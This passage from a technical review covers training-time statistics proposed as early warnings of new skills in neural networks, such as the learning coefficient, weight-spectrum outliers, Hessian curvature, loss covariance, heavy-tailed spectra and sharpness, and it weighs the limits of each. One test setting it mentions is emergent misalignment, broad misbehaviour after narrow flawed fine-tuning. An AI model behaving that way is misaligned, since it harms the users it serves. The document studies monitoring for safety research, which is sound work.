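The user has to choose the step size, β, γ, the batch size, the number of independent chains of samples and the length of each chain. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps per checkpoint for the language model, which had about 3 million parameters, and 10 chains of 5,000 steps for a smaller transformer trained on regression problems. The language model's checkpoints took around 200 GPU hours in total, though later runs with fewer chains took about two hours each on Google's TPU chips. The estimate diverges if the steps are too large and doesn't settle before the chain ends if they are too small. If the pull is too weak, the chain moves to a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

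Hoogland and colleagues recommend plotting the running estimate along each chain to catch these failures. They tuned the settings on final checkpoints and then checked them on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can cause divergence earlier. This procedure is hard to use for live monitoring because the final checkpoint doesn't exist yet.

In theory, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull, and they regard the reason as an open problem. To date the stages of development, they smoothed the LLC curve and marked its plateaus as the boundaries between stages. The dates depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is taken against the training step or its logarithm,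 and how close to zero the slope must be to count as a plateau.

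## What theory says about advance warning

Theory can show which of these statistics we should expect to change early. Random matrix theory and the physics of tipping points each describe conditions under which a measurable quantity changes before a new skill appears, but these conditions are hard to recognize in a real training run. Singular learning theory predicts a change at the transition itself. The stability theory of gradient descent mostly explains why sharpness changes when no new skill is about to appear.

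### Outliers in the weight spectrum

Training starts from random weights and adds structure to them. A simple model of the result is

W = X + θuvᵀ,

where X is an N × N matrix of independent noise with variance 1/N, u and v are vectors of length 1, and θ is the strength of the added structure. The term θuvᵀ stands for one thing the layer has learned, namely to respond to the input direction v with the output direction u.

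For large N, the noise alone has singular values between 0 and 2. In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved for a broad class of noise matrices that an added direction moves the largest singular value only if its strength θ exceeds a threshold, which is 1 in this model. Above the threshold, the largest singular value is θ + 1/θ, and the squared overlap between the top singular vector and the true direction is 1 − 1/θ², where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

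| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

Mathematicians call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. At θ = 0.9, the matrix contains the learned direction, but its largest singular value is the same as for pure noise. At θ = 1.1, the outlier is only 0.009 past the edge, about the size of the random fluctuation at the edge of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

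An outlier is therefore evidence of structure that the layer has already learned. It could still appear before a skill does, if the skill needs several parts and one of them forms first. The attention component that Howe used to predict repeated-sequence copying is one such part. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a delay between the outlier and the skill, or show what function the outlier serves.

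Statistics of the whole matrix are poor at detecting a single outlier. In a 1,000 × 1,000 noise matrix, the singular values sum to about 849. Raising the largest from 2 to 2.17 changes the sum by 0.02 percent, so effective rank would hardly change.

The theorem also assumes that the added direction is independent of the noise. During training, each gradient step depends on the current weights, so the independence can fail. (For matrices assembled from successive weight updates, the threshold turns out to be uninformative, as the grokking experiments below show.)

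### When the outlier appears during training

Several papers from 2026 follow the outlier through training in models simple enough to solve. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, study a linear network that learns to imitate a "teacher" matrix containing a single direction of strength 1. With unlimited data, each gradient step of size ε moves the weights a fixed fraction of the way to the teacher:

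W ← (1 − ε)W + εW*.

The initial noise shrinks while the learned direction grows. If the matrix is square and the initial noise has the same scale as X above, the outlier appears when the noise has shrunk by half and the network has learned half of the teacher's direction. At ε = 0.01, this happens after 69 steps. By then, the loss has fallen by 75 percent, because the remaining error has halved and the loss is proportional to its square. The loss falls exponentially, with no bend in the curve where the outlier appears.

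When the outlier appears also depends on the size of the initial weights. If they are three times larger, it appears only after the network has learned three quarters of the direction, but if they are three times smaller, it appears after a quarter. The same learning process can therefore produce an early or a late outlier, so the outlier's timing is a doubtful measure of when a skill begins.

Park and colleagues extend the calculation for the first training step to networks with nonlinear units, and their simulations show similar behaviour over more steps. They also find aligned outliers in deep networks trained on real data. At large step sizes, however, outliers can be unrelated to the teacher or lose their alignment as training continues. To tell useful outliers from spurious ones without knowing the teacher, they compare the top eigenvectors of runs that start from different random weights.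 Agreement suggests that the direction comes from the data. The check requires at least one extra training run, so it is practical for toy networks but not for frontier language models.

An outlier can also disappear. In *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) add noise to the training targets and let the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In their main example, the inputs are ten times smaller along half of the directions, so the network learns those directions 100 times more slowly. The fast directions reveal the teacher early, but the slow ones keep fitting noise, which widens the bulk of the spectrum until it covers the outlier again.

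In this model, the outlier never appears, appears and stays, or appears for a limited time, depending on the strength of the signal. When the signal is weak, the teacher's direction still enters the weights but never becomes visible in the spectrum. When the outlier is temporary, the best moment to stop training falls while it is visible, so its disappearance is a sign of overfitting. Monitoring only widely spaced checkpoints could miss a temporary outlier entirely. Coeurdoux and colleagues analyse the sum of the weight matrix and its transpose, which is easier to solve than the singular values, so the exact times they derive for the outlier don't transfer to the statistics in the previous section.

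The threshold in the table assumes that the density of the noise spectrum falls to zero like a square root at its edge, which is the usual case. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the density falls to zero faster than linearly, the overlap with the true direction jumps at the threshold instead of growing from zero. In matrices of finite size, informative outliers then appear well below the theoretical threshold, at signal strengths that vary considerably between random matrices. If trained layers have such edges, the first visible outlier could appear at quite different stages of learning in two runs with identical settings.

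### A Hessian signal that comes first

The best theoretical case for an early signal concerns the Hessian. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks that have to find a few relevant directions among thousands of input dimensions. Some of these directions are easy to find because the gradient points towards them from the start, but others are hard. For example, if the correct answer is the square of the input's component along some direction, an input and its mirror image have the same answer. Their contributions to the early gradient therefore cancel on average, leaving no useful information about that direction.

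Gradient descent learns the easy directions in a few steps, after which the gradient is small. If there is enough data, the Hessian at this stage has negative eigenvalues separated from the rest, with eigenvectors partly aligned with the hard directions. The loss curves downward along these eigenvectors, so a tiny component of the weights along one of them grows a little at each step until the network has learned that direction.

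Here the curvature changes while the weights are still almost unrelated to the direction they will learn. In 5,000 dimensions, a random starting vector has an overlap of about 0.014 with any given direction, so the component along the learned direction has to grow about 70-fold. This takes 45 steps at a steady 10 percent per step and 428 steps at 1 percent, which gives a rough estimate of the possible lead time. Weaker negative curvature gives a longer warning, but a weak outlier is also harder to distinguish from the bulk.

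Montanari and Wang calculate that, for a single neuron learning the squared target, the outlier appears above about 6.0 training examples per input dimension. The best efficient algorithm needs only 0.5. Below the neuron's threshold, the theory predicts neither an aligned outlier nor learning of the hard direction, so in this model the signal is both early and specific.

With 17.5 examples per dimension and 5,000 dimensions, training showed a form of grokking. The training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its starting value. Later, the neuron aligned with the target and the gap between the two losses closed. According to the theory, this delay grows as the amount of data falls toward the threshold because the negative outlier moves closer to the bulk and the escape along it slows down.

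The proof shows that the outlier exists after a fixed number of steps, when the hard directions are still unlearned. The claim that the outlier then drives the learning, over a time that grows with the logarithm of the dimension, rests on a heuristic argument and simulations. The proof also covers only networks with a fixed number of neurons, random inputs and a frozen second layer.

Sharpness, the usual statistic, covers only the top of the Hessian's spectrum. This signal is at the negative end, so monitoring it in practice would require something like the Lanczos method. The monitor would also have to separate the relevant eigenvalue from many others. Granziol and Juarev found that language models can have large negative eigenvalues on text they haven't fitted, so detecting one wouldn't prove that a new skill is about to form.

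### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists use a different method to look for tipping points. They expect a system that is about to lose stability to recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect physicists call critical slowing down.

The same effect follows from a simple model of gradient descent. Suppose one weight sits near a minimum with curvature h, and y is its distance from the minimum. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies y by 1 − ηh, and the random choice of training examples adds noise with variance s²:

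y ← (1 − ηh)y + noise.

Once the fluctuations have settled, their variance V must satisfy V = (1 − ηh)²V + s², so

V = s² / [1 − (1 − ηh)²].

The correlation between y at one step and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is 1 − ηh. If ηh is 0.1, half of a disturbance disappears in about 7 steps, the variance is 5.3s², and the autocorrelation is 0.9. If the minimum flattens until ηh is 0.01, halving the disturbance takes 69 steps, the variance rises to 50s², and the autocorrelation rises to 0.99. Early-warning methods in other fields rely mainly on these two increases, as Ngueuleweu (2026) notes in *Eigenvector rotation precedes eigenvalue-based early-warning signals*.

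Whether the minimum flattens beforehand depends on the kind of transition. Consider the loss

L(x) = x⁴/4 + ax²/2.

For positive a, the function has one minimum at x = 0, with curvature a. As a falls to zero, this minimum becomes flat. When a turns negative, the minimum splits in two, at √(−a) and −√(−a), and the system moves continuously away from zero. This is a second-order transition, and the flattening gives advance warning of it.

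A first-order transition is a jump between two separate minima. The loss

L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4 + bx

has one minimum near x = −1 and another near x = 1. When b changes from negative to positive, the left one becomes the deeper of the two. At the moment of the switch, both have curvature 2, so neither has flattened. A system with enough noise to cross the barrier can jump without any slowing down beforehand.

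With little noise, the system would instead stay in the right-hand minimum until it vanished at b ≈ 0.385. The minimum's curvature would fall to zero as b approached that value, and the usual warnings would appear. A sudden jump in behaviour can therefore occur with or without a precursor.

Neural network training fits this picture only loosely. The weights are usually still moving downhill, and a plateau may be a saddle, where disturbances in some directions grow instead of fading. The noise s² also depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the data, so the variance can rise while the curvature stays the same. In the second-order case, the direction that matters is the one with the least curvature, so sharpness, the curvature in the most curved direction, could stay constant throughout.

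### Tracking losses that fluctuate together

In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026), Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed applying these ideas to neural networks by tracking the losses on individual examples. Unlike memorizing one example, learning a new skill affects many examples at once. When the optimizer begins to explore a direction that matters for the skill, the losses on those examples should start to fluctuate together, perhaps before their average falls.

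To measure this, Hennick and Corlouer record the loss on each of a fixed set of probe examples at regular intervals and compute the covariance matrix of the losses over a sliding window. They call this matrix the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, after a similar object in quantum physics. Their warning signal is the variance of its eigenvalues, which they call the spectral heat capacity. They also compute the participation ratio of the eigenvalues to estimate the number of independent patterns of fluctuation.

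If the losses on four probe examples each have variance 1 and fluctuate independently, all four eigenvalues are 1, the spectral heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If every pair of losses instead has a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The spectral heat capacity rises to 0.75 and the participation ratio falls to 2.3, although the average loss and the variance of each loss are unchanged.

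The method needs only forward passes on the probe set, so it takes much less compute than a Hessian spectrum. But it requires recording the losses during training, because checkpoints saved thousands of steps apart don't show the fluctuations in between.

Hennick and Corlouer argue that the alarm can also work for some first-order transitions. In their account, the optimizer sometimes has to find a narrow valley in the loss before it can descend. While it turns towards the valley, the losses on the affected examples move together, even if no minimum has flattened. They tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads and emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed task. They knew where the transition was in all four settings, and the spectral heat capacity rose before it with essentially no tuning.

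This is encouraging evidence that the statistic can change first. It is much weaker evidence that the statistic would work as an alarm, since Howe points out that the paper reports no lead time, calibration, false alarm rate or comparison with a simpler baseline. In Howe's separate grokking experiments, a spectral probe that needed no labels initially gave 34,200 steps of warning. But in a confirmation test with rules fixed in advance, it gave warnings in new runs that never generalized, and it turned out to be responding largely to changes Howe had made to the training setup.

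Two features of the covariance method could cause similar problems. First, if all the losses fall steadily during the window, they are strongly correlated, even if the model is only getting better at something it already does. Subtracting each loss's trend would reduce this effect but could also remove part of a real signal. Second, unless the matrix is rescaled, doubling the size of every fluctuation multiplies the spectral heat capacity by 16 without making the losses any more coordinated. A smaller batch could enlarge the fluctuations in this way.

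The choice of probe examples also matters, because their losses contain no sign of the new skill if none of them depends on it. As with ordinary tests, someone has to guess beforehand what the model might learn.

### Singular learning theory and the switch between solutions

Singular learning theory describes an idealized learner that doesn't take gradient steps. It assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrives, by the rules of Bayesian statistics. After n examples, the probability of a small region of weights is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

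F ≈ nG + λ log n.

G is the average loss at the region's minimum, λ is its local learning coefficient (LLC), and the logarithm is natural. The first term penalizes poor fit, and the second comes from the volume argument in the previous section. After n examples, only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum remain plausible, and the volume of these weights shrinks in proportion to (1/n)^λ. A simple solution has a small λ and keeps more of its volume.

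Now compare a simple solution with a complex one that fits better. Let δG be the complex solution's advantage in loss and δλ its excess in LLC. The learner switches from the simple solution to the complex one when the two free energies are equal, at the sample size n that satisfies

n / log n = δλ / δG.

With δλ = 100 and δG = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1,000 and n is about 9,100. The switch is sharp. The formula favours the simple solution by about 36,000 to 1 at 9,000 examples and the complex one by about 1,500 to 1 at 9,200. Someone who examined the learner's most probable weights just before the switch would find only the simple solution.

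This is a first-order transition, since two separate solutions exchange places and neither has to change shape beforehand. The theory predicts that the loss falls and the LLC rises at the switch, but it gives no reason to expect the old solution's LLC to change earlier.

In principle, one could calculate when the switch will happen, but this requires δλ and δG, and hence some knowledge of a solution the model hasn't reached. A previous run might supply estimates of both, but the forecast would still be sensitive to errors in them. If the true δG were 0.09 instead of 0.1, the switch would come at about 10,300 examples.

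*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning, where G becomes the regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward). They note that the calculation of the critical sample size ignores smaller terms whose effect is hard to determine theoretically. A different prior (the probabilities the learner starts with) can delay or eliminate a switch.

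The larger gap is between this learner and gradient descent. A network in training has one set of weights, not a probability for every set, and it can't jump to a distant solution just because that solution has become more probable. One conjecture is that each sudden transition in ordinary training corresponds to a Bayesian switch, but Elliott and colleagues, whose LLC measurements on trained agents are covered later, treat the exact relationship as an open problem. The theory is therefore a good reason to use the LLC to identify and date transitions, but it doesn't support using a rise in the LLC as advance warning.

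### The edge of stability

The slowing-down model also explains the limit of 2/η on sharpness. If the curvature h exceeds this limit, the factor 1 − ηh is below −1, so the weight jumps across the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and a small error grows more than 100-fold in 50 steps. In the linear network of Park and colleagues, the curvature is 1, so training diverges if the step size is above 2.

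A real network usually doesn't diverge at this point, because its curvature changes as the weights move. Instead, its sharpness hovers at the edge of stability. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this finding to several groups.

At the edge, sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. In two runs with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02, sharpness would hover near 200 and 100, even if both runs acquired the same skills at the same time. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 during a run raises the limit from 200 to 2,000, so sharpness could rise enough to trigger an alarm set to go off when it doubles.

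Multiplying sharpness by the learning rate removes the most obvious part of this effect. If the product stays near 2, training is at the edge of stability, and a rise in raw sharpness is not evidence of a new skill. A change in the product would be more interesting, although batch size and the choice of optimizer can also cause one. Convincing evidence would require a comparison with runs that have the same schedule but can't learn the skill.

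The start of training is also an unreliable baseline. Zhou and colleagues trained pairs of identical image classifiers and made a change of size 10⁻⁷ to the weights of one network at different points in training. For one architecture, a change made before about step 2,500 could lead the two networks to separate valleys of the loss, where they disagreed on many test images. The same change made later had far less effect. For another architecture, the effect weakened somewhere between steps 100 and 500. An alarm that takes its baseline from this early period may detect only that training has become more stable.

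Large fluctuations in the weights are also ambiguous, because the formula for V gives the same variance, 5.3s², for a nearly flat direction with ηh = 0.1 and a very steep one with ηh = 1.9. The lag-1 autocorrelation distinguishes them, since it is +0.9 in the flat direction, where the weight drifts slowly, and −0.9 in the steep one, where it jumps from side to side. An alarm based on variance alone could therefore mistake the edge of stability for critical slowing down.

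## Comparisons across finished models

The simplest test of a statistic uses only finished models. Researchers compute the statistic for each model and check whether it ranks them by quality. A good ranking suggests that the statistic depends on something that matters for performance, but it doesn't show that the statistic changes before performance does. Suppose one model ends training with a tail exponent α of 2.5 and 90 percent test accuracy, and another ends with 4 and 70 percent. α ranks the two correctly, even if in both runs it fell 2,000 steps after the accuracy had risen.

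A statistic that ranks finished models poorly could still be a useful early signal. It could jump before each new skill appears and then settle at a level that depends mostly on the learning rate. Comparing finished models would show this effect of the learning rate, which is useful because anything that changes a statistic without affecting model quality can also cause a false alarm.

### Heavy tails in hundreds of public models

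In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) examined hundreds of public models, mostly image classifiers. They ran WeightWatcher on the downloaded weights, without training any models or using any data, and compared the results with test accuracies that others had reported.

Their main statistic was weighted alpha, which multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of that layer's largest eigenvalue, then averages over layers. A simpler statistic, the log spectral norm, averages this logarithm alone and needs no power-law fit. For both, a smaller value should mean a better model. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. Its last two rows come from the supplement to the study's preprint, *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020), which covers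 211 image classifiers in 27 series.

| Series | Models | R², weighted alpha | R², log spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| VGG, larger collection | 12 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| ResNet, bird photographs | 6 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Three of the strong-looking results in the first four rows come from series of only four to six models, which differ mainly in depth. Almost any quantity that changes steadily with depth would rank those models well. In 15 of the 27 series in the supplement, weighted alpha had a higher R² than both simple measures of matrix size. For the bird photographs, it ranked the models slightly in the wrong order.

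The selection of models also favoured the method. The researchers removed two EfficientNet models as outliers after looking at the plots, and dropped a whole series because it showed no trend with the norms. Their summary includes only series in which the statistics correlated positively with test error, so it can't show how often the method fails.

A different problem arose with the study's language models, where weighted alpha wrongly ranked OpenAI's GPT above GPT2-small. The two models have the same number of layers, but GPT2-small had more and better training data. Lower values are meant to indicate better models, yet weighted alpha was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small, because many of GPT's matrices had abnormally small largest eigenvalues. The plain average of α ranked the models correctly. Some layers of GPT had exponents as high as 12, while every layer of GPT2-small was at 6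 or below.

Among the three larger GPT-2 models, weighted alpha tracked size better than average α. It fell from 9.74 to 7.67 to 7.17 as size increased, while average α went from 3.82 to 3.97 to 3.81. Martin and colleagues therefore suggest using average α to tell poorly trained models from well-trained ones, and weighted alpha to rank models that are already good. This rule is workable for someone who already knows whether a model is well trained, but monitoring is meant to establish that.

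There is good evidence for the broader idea that a model's quality can be predicted from its weights. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), predictors trained on simple weight statistics ranked small image classifiers by accuracy with an R² above 0.98. The researchers released 120,000 networks for further work. But such a predictor has to be trained on networks whose accuracy is already known, and its success doesn't show that α in particular predicts accuracy.

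### What else moves α

Architecture has a large effect on α. Martin and colleagues found that α climbed from about 2 in the early layers of the VGG models to about 5 in the later convolutional ones, stayed near 2 almost throughout the deepest ResNet, and ranged up to 8 in the DenseNets. They advise caution when comparing very different architectures. Matrix shape also affects α, as Hu and colleagues showed with their correction for elongated matrices.

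Differences between architectures can reverse a trend, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose two shallow networks have α values of 3.0 and 2.5 and accuracies of 80 and 82 percent, and two deep ones have α values of 4.0 and 3.5 and accuracies of 90 and 92 percent. At each depth, the network with the smaller α is more accurate, but across all four networks accuracy tends to rise with α.

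Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, studied about 150 image classifiers from a public competition. The models came in groups of fixed depth, and within each group the organizers had varied settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay. In every group, average α fell as test accuracy rose. On one of the two tasks, the trend reversed across the pooled groups.

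They responded by using weighted alpha, which removed the reversal on that task but lost most of the signal on the other. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It should be negative here, because a smaller α should go with higher accuracy. Within groups on the other task, τ averaged −0.41 for plain α and +0.11 for weighted alpha. In one group it reached +0.70 for weighted alpha, a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

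Depth stays fixed during a single run, so these reversals mainly affect comparisons between models. The learning rate is a more serious problem for monitoring because it usually changes during training. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the learning rate, the amount of data, and the width and depth of the network. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Among models with the best settings for their amount of data, those with heavier tails tended to translate better. When they included models trained at very high learning rates, the overall trend reversed.

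Yang and colleagues reply that the theory is meant for well-tuned models, and that researchers should keep poorly trained models from biasing the results. That is reasonable when choosing among good models to download, but a safety monitor can't exclude badly tuned runs, because it has to work before anyone knows how a run will turn out.

Their study also distinguishes test performance from the generalization gap, which is the difference between training and test performance. A model with 20 percent training error and 25 percent test error has a smaller gap than one with 5 and 15 percent, but it performs worse on the test. In the translation experiments, measures of the size of the weights mostly tracked the gap and often ranked models in the opposite order to their BLEU scores. Measures of the spectrum's shape tracked BLEU scores better. The abstract reports a similar advantage for heavy-tail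 measures in a wider analysis that included 51 public language models.

Yang and colleagues also tracked the statistics during each of the 360 training runs, which is closer to monitoring. The statistics that had the highest median correlations with BLEU came from fitting an exponential curve or a power law with an exponential cut-off, not from plain α. One of them also distinguished underfitted from overfitted runs, so it did more than drift in one direction. But a rank correlation over a run doesn't show whether the statistic or BLEU changed first. If BLEU rose throughout training, even the epoch number would correlate with it perfectly.

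These comparisons are all correlational, but Xiao and colleagues tried an intervention, adding penalties to the loss that push the weight spectra towards heavier tails. On two small image datasets, three-layer networks trained with these penalties all reached higher test accuracy than networks trained without any, which is some evidence that heavy tails help. However, one of the penalties was weighted alpha, which a network can also reduce by shrinking its largest eigenvalue. Penalizing the largest singular value directly also raised accuracy slightly on one dataset, from 89.19 to 89.27 percent, so the benefit may not come entirely from the tail.

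### Sharpness and the rescaling objection

Sharp minima should generalize worse than flat ones if the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A model at the training minimum then sits slightly to one side of the test minimum. With curvature h and a shift of s, this raises its test loss by ½hs². For a shift of 0.1, the increase is 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and 1 if it is 200. In early experiments consistent with this, networks trained with very large batches performed worse and ended at sharper minima.

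In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that one can change the curvature of a network without changing what the network computes. Take a two-layer network with one weight per layer,

f(x) = v · ReLU(wx),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying w by c and dividing v by c leaves the function exactly the same.

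Now train the network on a single example, x = 1 with target 1, using the loss ½(f(x) − 1)². Any positive weights with vw = 1 fit it perfectly. At such a point, the Hessian is

| | w | v |
|---|---|---|
| **w** | v² | vw |
| **v** | vw | w² |

and its eigenvalues are 0 and v² + w². With w = v = 1, the sharpness is 2. With c = 10, the weights become w = 10 and v = 0.1, and the sharpness is 100.01. The two networks give the same answer to every input, so they must generalize equally well.

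Gradient descent doesn't pick c at random, so the objection doesn't rule out a correlation among networks trained in similar ways. The objection still matters for monitoring, because weight decay alone could move the lopsided network back towards equal weights and lower its sharpness from about 100 to about 2.

Researchers responded with adaptive sharpness, which allows each weight to move only in proportion to its size. In the example, this means multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. Every entry then becomes 1 at any solution, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 whatever c is. Adaptive sharpness removes the rescaling problem, but only experiments can show whether it predicts generalization.

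### Large tests of sharpness

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) recounts the earlier debate. Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared many measures on a large set of small image classifiers and found that some forms of sharpness correlated strongly with generalization. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues criticized the method because averaging can hide failures. A measure that works for nine kinds of change in the training settings and reverses for the tenth still has a good average. They argued for judging a measure by how well it holds up across different settings.

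Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger, more modern networks. They mainly used a worst-case version, which is the largest rise in loss when every weight can change by up to a small percentage of its size. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set, which should have made the test easier to pass.

The first collection consisted of 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 percent. Sharpness had either no correlation with test error or a negative one, in which case the flattest models tended to make the most errors. The second collection consisted of 72 versions of CLIP, an image model that learns from captions. Nearly all were fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness didn't predict which models did best on ordinary test images. On drawings and other unusual images, flatter models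 were consistently worse.

The third collection bears most directly on misgeneralization. It consisted of 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed and performed almost equally well on the ordinary test, but their error rates on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 45 to 95 percent. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, so sharpness couldn't show which copies would do badly on those sentences.

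The learning rate explains much of the pattern. In a more controlled experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on a small image dataset and kept only those with at most 1 percent training error. Higher learning rates gave lower adaptive sharpness, much as they limit ordinary sharpness at the edge of stability. A high learning rate often improves generalization when a network trains from scratch, so flatter networks tend to generalize better. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can damage robust features from the original training, which can reverse the correlation.

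Even in the controlled experiment, the correlation for ResNets was strong only within groups trained with the same data augmentation. Across groups, it was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers first normalized the networks' outputs. For the transformers, it reached −0.68 without normalization.

A better definition of sharpness cannot fix this for every dataset either. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a simple linear model with one coefficient per input, in which a suitably scaled average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and the worst-case version equals the largest absolute value. A solution with coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with (1, 1, 1, 1) (2 against 4), but sharper in the worst case (2 against 1). The average-case version is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case version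 is better when all of them do. Choosing between them therefore requires some prior knowledge of how many inputs matter.

### Using the whole Hessian spectrum

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, argue that a single eigenvalue provides too little information. At the edge of stability, the weights keep moving within a bounded set instead of settling at one point. The researchers try to measure how complicated this set is with a quantity they call the sharpness dimension.

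As in the slowing-down model, each gradient step multiplies the size of a small error along a Hessian eigenvector by |1 − ηh|. Suppose η is 0.1 and the eigenvalues h are 25, 5 and 1. The factors, from largest to smallest, are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5. A short line can therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, and a small area by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, but a small volume shrinks to 0.675 of its size. The dimension lies between 2, where sizes still grow, and 3, where they shrink. The exact value uses logarithms:

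2 + (ln 1.5 + ln 0.9) / |ln 0.5| = 2.43.

In general, the dimension is the number of logarithms that can be added, starting with the largest, before the total falls below zero, plus a fraction for the next direction. If every factor is below 1, the dimension is zero. The full definition also averages over random batches and uses the largest stretching anywhere in the set.

Tuci and colleagues prove that the worst generalization gap over this set is at most a sum of terms, one of which grows with the square root of the sharpness dimension divided by the number of training examples. The proof assumes, among other things, that the loss is bounded and that the set exists. The bound concerns where training ends up, so it doesn't predict when a new skill will appear.

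The researchers first tested the sharpness dimension on networks with 12,960 weights, small enough to compute every eigenvalue. Across 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, it correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than the other measures they compared. The largest stretching factor on its own had a weak negative correlation with the gap. On a network with 278,800 weights, an approximate version of the sharpness dimension had the strongest correlation over the whole grid. When the researchers varied one setting at a time and averaged the results, a measure based on the path of the weights did slightly better.

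They then trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, from scratch on a small set of Wikipedia articles. Ordinary sharpness did not reliably indicate the gap between training and test loss. With the AdamW optimizer, its correlation with the gap was strongly negative, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. The approximate sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlation with the gap across the three optimizers.

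This is an improvement over sharpness, but the target was the gap, not test performance, and Yang and colleagues showed that the two can rank models in opposite orders. The measure also takes far more computation. A perfectly flat direction has a factor of 1 and counts as a whole dimension, so the result depends on the huge number of eigenvalues near zero, which are hard to estimate. For the smallest network, the approximate method used 500 Lanczos runs of 100 steps, or 50,000 Hessian-vector products. At the 22 seconds per product that Granziol and Juarev reported for a 32-billion-parameter model, 50,000 products would take nearly 13 days for one checkpoint.

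### A guarantee for small transformers

In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) prove a more specific link between curvature and generalization. They study functions that take a string of bits and return a sum of parities, where each parity records whether the number of 1s among certain bits is even. A function's difficulty depends on how many parities it contains and how many bits each one covers.

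They first build a transformer by hand to compute the function, and show that the trace of its Hessian grows at most in proportion to the number of parities times the cube of the number of bits in each. They then assume that training finds a network that fits the data perfectly, with smaller weights and lower average curvature than the hand-built one. A standard theorem limits the test loss of such a network after small random changes to its weights. In their experiments, trained networks met the assumption, with weight norms and curvature roughly 100 times lower than those of the hand-built network.

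With a measured value for one term, the bound for ten parities of two bits each in a 20-bit string becomes informative at 8,192 training examples, less than 1 percent of the roughly one million possible inputs. The purely mathematical version needs about 2 billion examples, far more than the number of possible inputs.

Small weights and low curvature are enough for good generalization on these functions, but a network with higher curvature may generalize just as well. The theorem is therefore compatible with the weak correlations that Andriushchenko and colleagues found, and it gives no reason to treat rising sharpness as a sign of worsening generalization.

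## Grokking experiments that track weight spectra

Unlike comparisons of finished models, grokking runs can show whether a statistic changes before performance does. Researchers have used these runs to track the tail exponent, effective rank and the spectrum of successive weight updates.

### The tail exponent and anti-grokking

Most grokking experiments end soon after the network generalizes, but Prakash and Martin (2025) trained for much longer in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*. They ran a three-layer network without weight decay on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST for 10 million steps, or two million passes over the images. Training accuracy levelled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy rose after about step 100,000 and peaked near step 1,000,000. It then fell to about 50 percent while training accuracy stayed perfect, a late collapse they named anti-grokking.

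In 2026, Prakash and Martin found the same pattern in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. In both collapses, the networks lost only part of what they had learned, although Prakash and Martin describe this as a return to chance. Guessing would score 10 percent on the digits and under 1 percent on the additions.

| | Before grokking | At peak test accuracy | After the collapse |
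|---|---|---|---|
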